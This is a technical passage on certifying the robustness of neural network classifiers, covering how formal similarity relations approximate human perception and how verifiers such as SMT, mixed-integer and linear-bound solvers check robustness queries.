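People can't judge whether each of the 10^374 variants of a digit still looks the same, so whoever writes the property has to replace human perception with a relation that a program can check. A certificate is useful only to the extent that this relation matches human judgement.

The standard could be that people cannot tell x′ from x, or that they see the difference but still give both the same label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real attacks that only work if nobody can see the change, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally, for example, can visibly alter the picture by cropping it or re-filming it from a television screen, because viewers only need to follow the fight. "Has the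 same true label" is an equivalence relation if every input has exactly one true label, whereas indiscriminability is in general only a tolerance relation.

A formal relation can differ from human judgement in two ways, and many relations differ in both. It can link inputs that people would label differently, in which case untargeted robustness requires the classifier to mislabel at least one of them. It can also omit pairs that people regard as the same, which an attacker can exploit without violating the certificate.

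| Stand-in | x′ counts as similar to x when | Symmetric | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-ball | its distance from x is at most ε | yes | no |
| Limited camera movement | a movement within the range turns x into x′ | only if the range includes the reverse movement | no |
| Learned perceptual distance | a network's features for the two are close enough | yes | no |
| Projected displacement | the change from x to x′ leads only a little way towards other labels | no | no |
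| Activation pattern | both follow the same pattern of active neurons | yes | only if no input follows two patterns |

### Norm balls

The ε-ball is still the usual stand-in for perceived similarity. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, follows earlier work in using the maximum norm, which limits how much each pixel's value may change.

Balls leave out many changes that people hardly notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image by one pixel. In a digit image with a white stroke on a black background, the shift turns some black pixels white, so the maximum-norm distance is 1, the largest possible.

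Balls also include changes that people do notice. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. This change has a Euclidean length of 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so a ball large enough to include the noisy image also includes the pineapple image.

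If brightness runs from 0 to 1, robustness under the maximum norm becomes an unreasonable requirement at ε = 0.5. Every ball then contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier can be robust at two images that it labels differently. Researchers have certified digit networks at ε = 0.4, which is close to this value.

### Certified, but wrong

Tramèr and colleagues tested one of these networks with *invariance-based adversarial examples*, changes that alter the true label but not the network's prediction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an earlier version of the method. A program takes a digit image and searches for an image of a different digit that is as close as possible to it after small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original towards that image, within the ε-ball. One of the researchers also edited 50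 images by hand.

Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Largest change per pixel | Made by | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

A proof shows that, for 87% of test images, the network gives the correct label of the original to every image within 0.4 of it. On the 100 program-made images at ε = 0.4, the network predicted the original label 96% of the time, but its predictions matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it covers many images in which people no longer see the original digit.

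Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the images within 0.3 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained for ε = 0.3 agreed on none. The sample is small, because people relabelled only a minority of the 100 images. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, though networks trained this way for large ε still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method was known to improve resistance to these examples while preserving robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

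An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred and clean, so images of different digits may be further apart in the dataset than they need to be. A network can then rely on a feature such as the number of bright pixels. This feature helps to predict "8" on MNIST, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

MNIST is an extreme case. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task where networks had been trained to resist large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that changes of 25/255 per pixel, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, can reliably mislead people. The more serious problem with small balls around photographs is probably that they leave out many images people would consider similar.

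### A distance that fits the labels

A better distance might avoid both errors. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given an aligned distance and one correctly labelled example per label, a program could classify every new input perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

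Ordinary norms fail this test at the boundary between two labels, because two inputs just on either side of it are closer to each other than to most inputs with their own label. The ideal perceptual relation of Mahloujifar and colleagues is similarly hard to construct, so in practice designers use relations that capture only part of human judgement.

### Named transformations

One stand-in for perceived similarity is a list of particular changes that people would accept. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies networks against camera movements. For one MNIST network, it proved robustness to rolls (rotation within the image plane) of up to 5° in 61% of cases, but to pitch changes of up to 5° in only 5%. For a traffic-sign network, it proved no cases for any of the six kinds of movement. Some low figures partly reflect the time limit. For example, on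 one CIFAR-10 network, the method proved 6% of cases for yaw changes and timed out 50 times.

These movements can change many pixels by large amounts, so small norm balls exclude them. The sets of movements exclude nearly all pixel noise. Like other rotations of limited size, these movements don't give a transitive relation. The relation isn't symmetric either, because the ranges in these experiments run from 0° to 5°. A roll of 5° turns x into x′, but turning x′ back into x takes a roll of −5°, which is outside the range.

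*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that people who run influence campaigns paraphrase text and crop or re-encode images, and that small maximum-norm balls include none of these changes. For text, researchers can already certify a classifier against every substitution from a declared list of synonyms. If each word belongs to exactly one group of synonyms, substitution gives an equivalence relation. Otherwise, a chain of substitutions can change the meaning, for instance from "warm" to "hot" to "spicy".

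*SoK* also describes attaching a false caption to an authentic photograph. The photograph doesn't change, so no relation between images can express this manipulation. To capture it, the property would have to cover the image, the claim and the context together.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes learning the list from data instead of writing it by hand. It uses sets S(x) of inputs that count as "equivalent" to x, such as pictures of one street sign under different amounts of snow. An equivalence relation must be transitive, but this definition doesn't require that. If S(x) allows a little more snow than x has, repeating that step eventually produces a sign that nobody can read.

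### Learned perceptual distances

A *perceptual distance* compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. DreamSim, the leading example in 2023, joins the features from three large networks into a vector f(x) and computes

d(x, x′) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Its developers fine-tuned it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people chose which of two images looked more like a reference image. DreamSim makes the same choice as people in 96.16% of cases.

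We can't use this score to decide how small d has to be for two images to look the same. The people who labelled NIGHT compared two candidates, but nobody asked them whether they could tell either one from the reference, so even a distance with a perfect score would need a threshold from another source.

With any useful threshold, the relation is symmetric but not transitive, and errors can add up faster than they do under a norm. Under a norm, two steps of length at most ε end at most 2ε from the start, because norms satisfy the triangle inequality. Perceptual distances generally do not. For example, if three feature vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°, each 30° step has a cosine distance of about 0.13, but the distance from the first vector to the last is 0.5.

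Perceptual distances are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, the problem they are meant to help with. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked DreamSim by making small changes to the reference image. They compared it with their own distance, LipSim, which they trained to imitate DreamSim using a network whose features never change by more than its input does. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people.

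| Euclidean length of the change | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.16% | 85.58% |
| 0.5 | 46.27% | 82.89% |
| 1.0 | 16.66% | 79.82% |
| 2.0 | 0.93% | 72.20% |
| 3.0 | 0.93% | 61.84% |

In another test, changes of length 1.0 raised the average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, which can be the distance between images of quite different things. A relation based on a DreamSim threshold can therefore exclude pairs that look identical, and an attacker can find such pairs.

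For LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues prove that changing one image by δ changes its distance to any other image by at most ‖δ‖. They also derive a certificate for the choice between two candidates x₀ and x₁. The gap between the two distances can shrink by at most ‖δ‖ · ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖, so the choice can't change as long as

‖δ‖ < gap / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖.

If the candidates' distances from the reference are 0.3 and 0.1, and their feature vectors are 0.5 apart, the choice is guaranteed to stay the same for changes shorter than (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4.

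The certificates for LipSim guarantee much less robustness than it shows under attack. For the version with a score of 85.58%, they cover 62.88% of cases at a perturbation length of about 0.14 and only 11.18% at about 0.42, although the score was still 82.89% under an attack of length 0.5. The true robustness lies somewhere between the certificates and the attack results. LipSim also agrees with people less often than DreamSim on unaltered images. Its guarantee shows that its distance is stable within a small Euclidean ball, but not that the distance matches perception.

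Later work narrowed the gap in agreement with human judgement. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports distances that perform about as well as DreamSim and resist attacks, though without a proof of robustness. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites findings that distances based on robust networks match human judgements more closely than those based on standard networks.

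Provable bounds also exist for *perceptual hashes*, short fingerprints that services use to recognise copies of known images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) computes a radius around an altered copy within which no further change can prevent a match. Having exactly the same fingerprint is an equivalence relation, but matching is again not transitive if the system also accepts nearly equal fingerprints.

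### Making direction matter

A norm treats a step towards another label like a step of the same length in any other direction. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that distinguishes them. They call a direction u *unsafe* at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The *projected displacement* of a change δ is

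max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ goes in the direction u, and g(x, u) is how far one can go in that direction before the label changes.

Suppose the only unsafe direction at x points right, and the label changes after 2 units. A change of 1 unit right and 10 units up is long but has a displacement of only 0.5. A change of 3 units right has a displacement of 1.5, and a change of 3 units left has a displacement of 0.

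This relation is not symmetric. Suppose the inputs are the nonzero numbers, with negative numbers labelled A and positive numbers labelled B. Moving from −1 to −0.1 covers nine tenths of the distance to the boundary, so the displacement is 0.9. Moving back leads away from the boundary, so the displacement is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the change from −0.1 to −1 is small enough for the inputs to count as similar, but the change from −1 to −0.1 is not. The relation is not transitive either. The steps from −1 to −0.5 and from −0.5 to −0.25 each have a displacement of 0.5, which is within the threshold, but going directly from −1 to −0.25 has a displacement of 0.75.

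However, chains cause no problem here, because Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the displacement between inputs with different true labels is always above 1. If the threshold is 1 or less, a chain of any length stays within one label, so a classifier that is always right is robust everywhere. Their theorem is consistent with the impossibility result for connected domains because they assume that the inputs with each label form an open set, so the domain has gaps between the labels, like the missing 0 in the example.

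Computing the exact displacement requires the true labels of all inputs, which are unavailable whenever a classifier is needed. Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it using 50 training images for each label other than x's. They treat the direction from x to each of these images as unsafe and assume that the label changes halfway to the image. The theorem doesn't apply to this approximation, which can miss any unsafe direction that the chosen images don't represent.

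The test used ImageNet photographs with 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog at different strengths. It treated the change from one photograph to another with a different label as unsafe. No threshold on the maximum norm separated the corruptions from the unsafe changes well. Projected displacement and DreamSim each had a threshold that excluded the unsafe changes and kept most of the corruptions.

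Replacing a whole photograph is an easy case, though, compared with the minimal edits Tramèr and colleagues used to turn one digit into another. Errors occur even in the paper's own illustration, a picture of rose hips. Motion blur leaves the label unchanged but has a displacement of 1.30, above the threshold of 1.

### Regions defined by neuron activations

Balls around known images rarely contain new images of the same thing. In an MNIST example from *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023), a test image of a 1 was 0.53 from the nearest training image in the maximum norm, but an adversarial example that the network labelled "8" was only 0.2 from that training image. No correct certificate for a ball around the training image could therefore have covered the test image.

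One proposal uses the network's own neurons to define similarity. In the networks studied, each neuron is either active (positive output) or inactive on a given input. A digit's *activation pattern* records which neurons are active on at least 99% of its training images and which are inactive on at least 99%. An input follows the pattern if all of these neurons are in their recorded states, whatever the states of the other neurons. Two inputs count as similar if they follow the same pattern.

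Lowering the required percentage adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it and the region shrinks. The counts below are for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Required share of training images | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

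At 100%, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any pair of digits, an input that follows both digits' patterns. Such an input links the two digits, so the relation is not transitive. At 99%, they used the verifier Marabou and some simple checks to prove that no input can follow two patterns. The relation is therefore an equivalence relation on the inputs that follow a pattern, and each pattern defines one equivalence class.

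For the digit 1, they also proved that every input that follows the 99% pattern gets the label "1". This region includes 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, the 84% reported in the paper's abstract. Across all ten digits, the share is 78%. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for patterns that constrain fewer neurons and so cover larger regions.

These regions are far larger than balls, but the network under test defines them. In the example above, the image that the network mislabels "8" doesn't follow the pattern for 1, although people would see a 1. The certificate remains true because it leaves that image out. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their search regions can include "garbage" images, and they didn't ask people to label the inputs that follow a pattern. A system could refuse to answer when an input follows no pattern, but it would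 reject about a fifth of ordinary test digits.

### Counterexamples that people would accept

A relation that links inputs with different true labels can also cause false alarms. A verifier may report a network's change of answer from 0 to 6 as a failure, even though the altered image looks like a 6. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how often this happens.

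An *oracle* O is an idealised expert who assigns each image the set of labels that fit it. A counterexample x′ is a *false positive* if the classifier's label F(x′) is in O(x′), and a *true positive* otherwise. Under this oracle, "shares a label with" is only a tolerance relation, because it need not be transitive. An image with the labels {0, 6} shares a label with a clear 0 and with a clear 6, but those two images share none.

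Asking people about thousands of images would take too long, so Afzal and colleagues replaced the oracle with an *ensemble*, a group of other networks that vote. For MNIST, a label counted as fitting if at least three of nine networks predicted it, and for CIFAR-10, if at least four of 13 did. If no label had enough votes, they lowered the threshold.

They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three networks for each dataset, using 1,000 random images per dataset. The balls had a maximum-norm radius ε of 0.03 or 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They then checked the ensemble's verdicts by hand for one network per dataset at ε = 0.03.

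| Counterexamples | False positives, MNIST | False positives, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All networks, judged by the ensemble | 190 of 3,320 (5.7%) | 75 of 2,231 (3.4%) |
| One network, judged by the ensemble | 48 of 695 (6.9%) | 12 of 615 (2.0%) |
| The same network, judged by hand | 79 of 695 (11.4%) | 35 of 615 (5.7%) |

The paper reports overall rates of 6.9% and 1.95%, but these match the results for a single network in each dataset. It also reports 12.86% for the manual check on MNIST, but its counts work out to 11.4%, which is consistent with its true-positive rate of 88.63%.

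The ensemble was a poor substitute for a person, finding only 35 of the 79 false positives on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. Some of its members had no robust training, and networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to *ensemble-guided robustness*. Let E(x) be the set of labels that the ensemble assigns to the original image x. A network is ensemble-guided robust at x if F(x′) ∈ E(x) for every x′ in the ball, including x itself. In the general form, every label outside E(x) is forbidden. Unlike affinity robustness, this property restricts only the predicted label. If the ensemble labels an image as both 1 and 7, a counterexample must now be a variant to which the network gives some third label.

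On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, this reduced the false positives to 22 of 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%. Afzal and colleagues conclude that standard local robustness is too conservative, and that verifiers can't certify networks that experts would trust. Their counts only weakly support this. Of the 993 images, the number with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, while true positives rose from 616 to 660. So for most of the images with a false positive, the ball also contained a variant that the network really did mislabel, but the standard query had returned a different one.

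The guided property can also miss errors. E(x) contains the labels that fit the original x, but whether a counterexample is a false positive depends on the labels that fit the variant x′. If E(x) is {1, 7}, the property still holds if the network answers "7" on a variant that looks only like a 1. The property also misses the invariance-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues, because a network that keeps its original answer never produces a counterexample.

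### How much of the input space a label fills

The stand-ins so far describe what lies near an image or what activates certain neurons. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied all the inputs that a network assigns to a label with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for that label and compared its dimension with that of natural images of the same thing.

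To sample the set for "cat", they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. One of their measures is the *participation ratio*,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where the λ_j are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the variance is equal in two directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is 2. If one of the two variances is nine times the other, it is about 1.2.

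A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a standard network, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was about 3,060 for each label, compared with about 10 for the dataset's photographs. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The pattern was the same for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its set for a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

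Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the network's "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost any image, including a photograph of a dog. In tests on 18 networks, they found, as predicted, that networks with higher accuracy under attack had sets of lower dimension, and that random images were further from lower-dimensional sets. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional sets, the samples began to look like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

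The human side of this comparison comes from dataset photographs, since nobody asked people to label random images. The datasets also leave out drawings of cats and slightly noisy cat photographs, which people would recognise too. Samples that start as noise and need only a tiny adjustment will keep nearly all the variation of the noise. They show that the network confidently labels many noise images "cat", but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 compares images collected in two different ways.

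The causal claim is also less certain than the correlation. To support it, Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid as a simple model of the set and calculate its distance from a random image. The average squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. But changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3, so the calculation explains the trend but not why attacks succeed with such small changes. For real networks, the measured distances did fall almost to zero.

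The results suggest that small balls are a limited stand-in for perceived similarity. A ball around a photograph extends equally in all 3,072 directions, so nearly all the images inside it are the same photograph with some noise. Natural images of cats vary along far fewer directions but over much greater distances, and most of them lie outside the ball, as do the noise images that the network confidently labels "cat". A network can therefore be certified robust at every test photograph and still confidently label a vast number of images in which people see nothing.

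## Checking one target label with a solver

Once an engineer has chosen a formal similarity relation, a program can check the robustness property without human judgments about which inputs look alike. Most verifiers do this by searching for a counterexample. Targeted robustness against t means that every input similar to x gets a label other than t, so a single x′ that is similar to x and gets the label t is a counterexample. If an exhaustive search finds no such x′, the property holds.

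### Turning a property into a query

A *query* is a list of constraints on an unknown input x′. It requires that x ~ x′, gives the equations that compute the logits from x′, and states how the output would violate the property. Only this last part depends on the output condition. With r as the reference label:

| Property | Condition on the logits in the query |
|---|---|
| Untargeted robustness | f_j(x′) ≥ f_r(x′) for at least one label j ≠ r |
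| Margin condition against t | f_t(x′) ≥ f_r(x′) |
| Targeted robustness against t | f_t(x′) ≥ f_j(x′) for every label j ≠ t |

The untargeted query joins its inequalities with "or", and the targeted query with "and". A tie counts as a violation in all three, so a proof holds however the classifier breaks ties.

A solver can give three answers:

- *Satisfiable* means that some x′ meets all the constraints. The solver normally returns this x′, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. A person may still agree with the new label, as with the false positives that Afzal and colleagues counted.
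- *Unsatisfiable* means that no such x′ exists. If the solver is sound, this proves the property for every similar input.
- *Unknown*, or a timeout, proves nothing in either direction.

A satisfiable margin query refutes only the margin condition, because a third label may have the highest logit at the input it returns.

An untargeted check that is split into one query per label can still prove robustness against some labels when the whole check fails. DeepSafe sends its solver a separate query for each label to be excluded. Suppose that, of nine queries for a digit image, seven are unsatisfiable, one is satisfiable and one times out. The network is not untargeted robust at that image, but it is proved robust against the seven labels whose queries were unsatisfiable.

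An unsatisfiable answer is harder to check than a satisfiable one because it comes with no input to try. According to Ladner and colleagues, a long-term goal of the VNN-COMP competition is for solvers to output a proof with each unsatisfiable answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the labels A, B and C, whose logits are:

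h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A = h₁ + h₂, B = h₁ + 0.6, C = h₁ + 0.4

At x = (1, 0) the logits are A = 2, B = 1.6 and C = 1.4, so the network predicts A. Call x′ similar to x if neither coordinate differs by more than 0.25. Then x′₁ lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and x′₂ between −0.25 and 0.25.

One way to try to exclude C is to compute a range for each logit. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so h₁ and h₂ do too. A is then between 1 and 3, and C is between 0.9 and 1.9. These ranges overlap, so we can't rule out that C exceeds A. The exact range of A is 1.5 to 2.5, which still overlaps the range of C.

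Separate ranges for A and C give too loose a bound on the margin because they pair the smallest A with the largest C. Both logits contain the same h₁, and these two extremes never occur together. Subtracting first cancels h₁ and leaves A − C = h₂ − 0.4, which is at least 0.1. The margin condition against C therefore holds, and so does targeted robustness against C.

The margin of A over B is h₂ − 0.6, which can be as low as −0.1. At (0.75, 0.25) the logits are A = 1.5, B = 1.6 and C = 1.4, so the network predicts B. The network is therefore robust against C at x, but it is not robust in the untargeted sense.

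The three properties hold for different ranges of ε. The smallest value of h₂ in the box is 1 − 2ε for ε up to 0.5. Untargeted robustness therefore holds for ε below 0.2, and the margin condition against C holds for ε below 0.3. Targeted robustness against C holds for every ε because B is always 0.2 above C. With ε = 0.35, the margin query returns inputs such as (0.65, 0.35), where C = 1.4 exceeds A = 1.3 but B = 1.6 is the highest.

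### Exact encodings

Apart from the ReLUs, everything in this network is linear. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, encodes each equation y = ReLU(z) as a choice between two linear cases:

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) handles such mixtures of logic and arithmetic. It picks a case for each ReLU, which leaves only linear constraints, and then uses linear programming to check whether they have a solution. If they have none, the solver identifies which choices conflict and rules out that combination. The verifier NeuralSAT works this way and uses quick estimates of the neurons' ranges to detect conflicts early.

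In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least 0.5 on every similar input, so both ReLUs always stay in the second case. Both neurons are therefore *stable*, and the query reduces to one linear program. An *unstable* neuron can be in either case, depending on the input. With 30 unstable neurons there are up to 2^30 combinations of cases, about a billion, though a solver that learns from conflicts usually needs to try far fewer.

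A *mixed-integer program* expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the constraints for y = ReLU(z) are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

They force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program that admits every real behaviour of the neuron and some impossible ones. If this program has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver fixes some of the a variables at 0 or 1 and solves the program again. The program admits fewer impossible behaviours when the range from l to u is narrower, so verifiers first try to compute narrow ranges.

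### Linear bounds

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in both 2025 and 2026, solves some small networks with mixed-integer programs but relies mainly on *linear bound propagation*. This method approximates each unstable neuron by two straight lines, one that never lies above the ReLU and one that never lies below it:

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. A stable neuron needs no approximation.

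To find a lower bound on a margin, the verifier starts from the formula for the margin and works backwards through the layers. It replaces each neuron that raises the margin with that neuron's lower line, and each neuron that reduces the margin with its upper line. It ends with a linear function of the inputs, whose minimum over a box is easy to find. In the example, the shared h₁ cancels before the verifier approximates anything, which leaves h₂ − 0.4. This becomes x₁ − x₂ − 0.4, and the minimum is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.1.

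Every choice of α gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step optimisation like that used to train networks, and runs the whole computation on graphics processors. The method is sound, since a positive lower bound proves the margin condition, but it is not complete, because a negative bound may mean only that the lines were too loose.

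### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately. Suppose the margin is

1.1 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), for z between −1 and 1.

Each ReLU has the range 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1.1 − 1 − 1 = −0.9. Reaching that value would require both ReLUs to be 1 at once. If the verifier splits the range at z = 0, one ReLU is always 0 in each half, and the lower bound in both halves is 0.1.

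Linear bounds prove this case without a split, because the two upper lines, (z + 1)/2 and (1 − z)/2, always add up to 1. They fail on a slightly different margin over the same range:

0.6 + 2·ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 0.5).

The margin's true minimum is 0.1, at z = 0. The upper line for the last term is 0.75·(z + 1), which makes the lower bound −0.15 at z = 0 for any α. Splitting at z = −0.5 fixes this. Below −0.5, both ReLUs are 0 and the margin is 0.6. Above −0.5, the last ReLU is exactly z + 0.5, and the lower bound becomes 0.1 − z + 2α·z. With α = 1/2, this bound is 0.1 everywhere, which completes the proof. With α = 0, the bound would fall to −0.9 at z = 1, and the verifier would have to split again.

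*Branch and bound* repeats these steps, discarding each part whose bound is positive and splitting the rest, until no parts remain or the verifier finds a real counterexample. For a ReLU network, the method is complete if the verifier splits on neurons and solves the final parts exactly, since fixing the case of every unstable neuron leaves a linear problem. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the technique that includes the split conditions, such as z ≥ 0, in the linear bounds.

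A verifier can also split the range of an input. This works well with five inputs but badly with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, because halving each range once would produce 2^3072 parts. PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

### Queries over an equivalence class

The same methods apply when similarity is an equivalence relation, provided that someone can write x ~ x′ as constraints a solver accepts. Suppose two images are equivalent if each 2 × 2 block of pixels has the same average brightness in both. For a fixed x, this is one linear equation per block:

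x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃ + x′₄ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄.

A digit image with 784 pixels has 196 blocks, so the query gains 196 equations, plus bounds of 0 and 1 on each pixel. SMT and mixed-integer solvers accept such equations directly.

If the small network's two inputs form one block and each lies in [0, 1], the class of (1, 0) consists of the points with x′₁ + x′₂ = 1. On this class h₁ is always 1, so the logits are A = 1 + h₂, B = 1.6 and C = 1.4. The network predicts A where h₂ is above 0.6 and B where it is below. The margin query against C is satisfiable, for instance at (0.5, 0.5), where A = 1. The targeted query against C is unsatisfiable because B exceeds C at every point in the class.

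Tools based on linear bounds usually expect a box of inputs. Dropping the equations and keeping only the pixel limits gives a box that contains the equivalence class. A proof for the box also holds for the class, but a counterexample may lie outside the class. In the two-input case, we can represent the class exactly by adding a linear layer in front of the network that turns a single number s into the input (1 − s, s). The query is then an ordinary one about s between 0 and 1.

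Some of the VNN-COMP benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues use the same two techniques for kinds of similarity that are hard to write as pixel constraints. One benchmark puts a generative network in front of a digit classifier. The generator takes an image and a few numbers and produces a sheared version of the image, and the query lets those numbers vary within a ball. A proof then covers the images this generator can produce, which may not include all real shears.

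MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, instead uses a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of camera movements. The box includes many images that no camera movement would produce, so a network can fail a query without being vulnerable to any movement in the range. safeNLP builds a similar box for sentences. It converts each sentence into 30 numbers, generates rewordings with the same meaning, and takes the smallest box that contains them all. A proof covers the rewordings in the box, but a rewording that wasn't among those generated may lie outside it.

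### When both inputs are free

All these queries fix x. To prove that a network is robust at every x, the verifier has to let both inputs vary, which takes two copies of the network in the query. For example, one of Bollig's specifications requires that two inputs from a region R get the same top label whenever they agree on a chosen set of coordinates. For a network that decides on loans, these could be all the coordinates except gender and ethnicity. Agreement on chosen coordinates is an equivalence relation, so this fairness property is untargeted robustness at every input in R. The query for its negation is satisfied by any x and x′ in R that agree on the chosen coordinates but get different top labels. One copy of the network computes the logits for x, and the other computes those for x′.

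The second copy makes the query more expensive in several ways:

- If each copy has n unstable neurons, the number of combinations can rise from 2^n to 2^(2n). With n = 20, that is from about a million to about a trillion.
- More neurons are unstable. At a fixed x with a small ε, most neurons may stay in one case, but they are much less likely to do so when x can be anywhere in R.
- The reference label is no longer known. With ten labels, the untargeted check at a fixed x has nine targets. With both inputs free there are 45 pairs of labels to exclude, or 90 if the relation is not symmetric.

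These are worst cases, not measured running times, but the network sizes used in practice suggest the same conclusion. The networks that Athavale and colleagues checked over all pairs of inputs had at most 500 hidden neurons, while VNN-COMP includes fixed-x queries on a network with 138 million parameters.

If the equivalence relation has a simple normal form, the query needs only one free input. Let N(x) be the normal form of x. A classifier F gives all members of each equivalence class the same label exactly when F(x) = F(N(x)) for every x. If images are equivalent when their block averages match, N(x) can replace each pixel with the average of its block, which is a linear operation. Two equivalent digit images have 784 + 784 − 196 = 1,372 independent values, while x and N(x) together have 784. The query still contains two copies of the network.

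This shortcut depends on transitivity, because it compares x with x′ by way of N(x). It also doesn't work for a targeted property. If one member of a class is labelled A, another is labelled C and the normal form is labelled B, then comparing each member with the normal form never pairs A with C. To prove that no input labelled A is equivalent to one labelled C, the verifier has to let both inputs vary.

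### How hard the queries are in theory

Bollig shows that deciding whether a query of this kind is satisfiable is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. Once the case for each ReLU is fixed, the rest of the query is a linear program, so a correct list of cases is quick to check. Finding such a list can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and all known methods for finding one take exponential time in the worst case. This applies both to queries at a fixed x and to queries with two copies of the network, since two copies form a larger network with more linear constraints.

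The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies a list of clauses such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃". The network represents each variable by a number between 0 and 1 and uses two small building blocks:

- 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃) is 1 if at least one of the three numbers is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. For a negated variable, 1 − r takes the place of r.
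- ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 is 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1, and negative for anything in between.

A single inequality can replace the several conditions that Bollig states on the outputs. Let the logit of t be the sum of all the blocks, and let the logit of r be the constant k, the number of clauses. Each clause contributes at most 1 and each variable at most 0, so the logit of t is at most k. It reaches k only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So on the ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose inputs are all 0.5, the margin query for t is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

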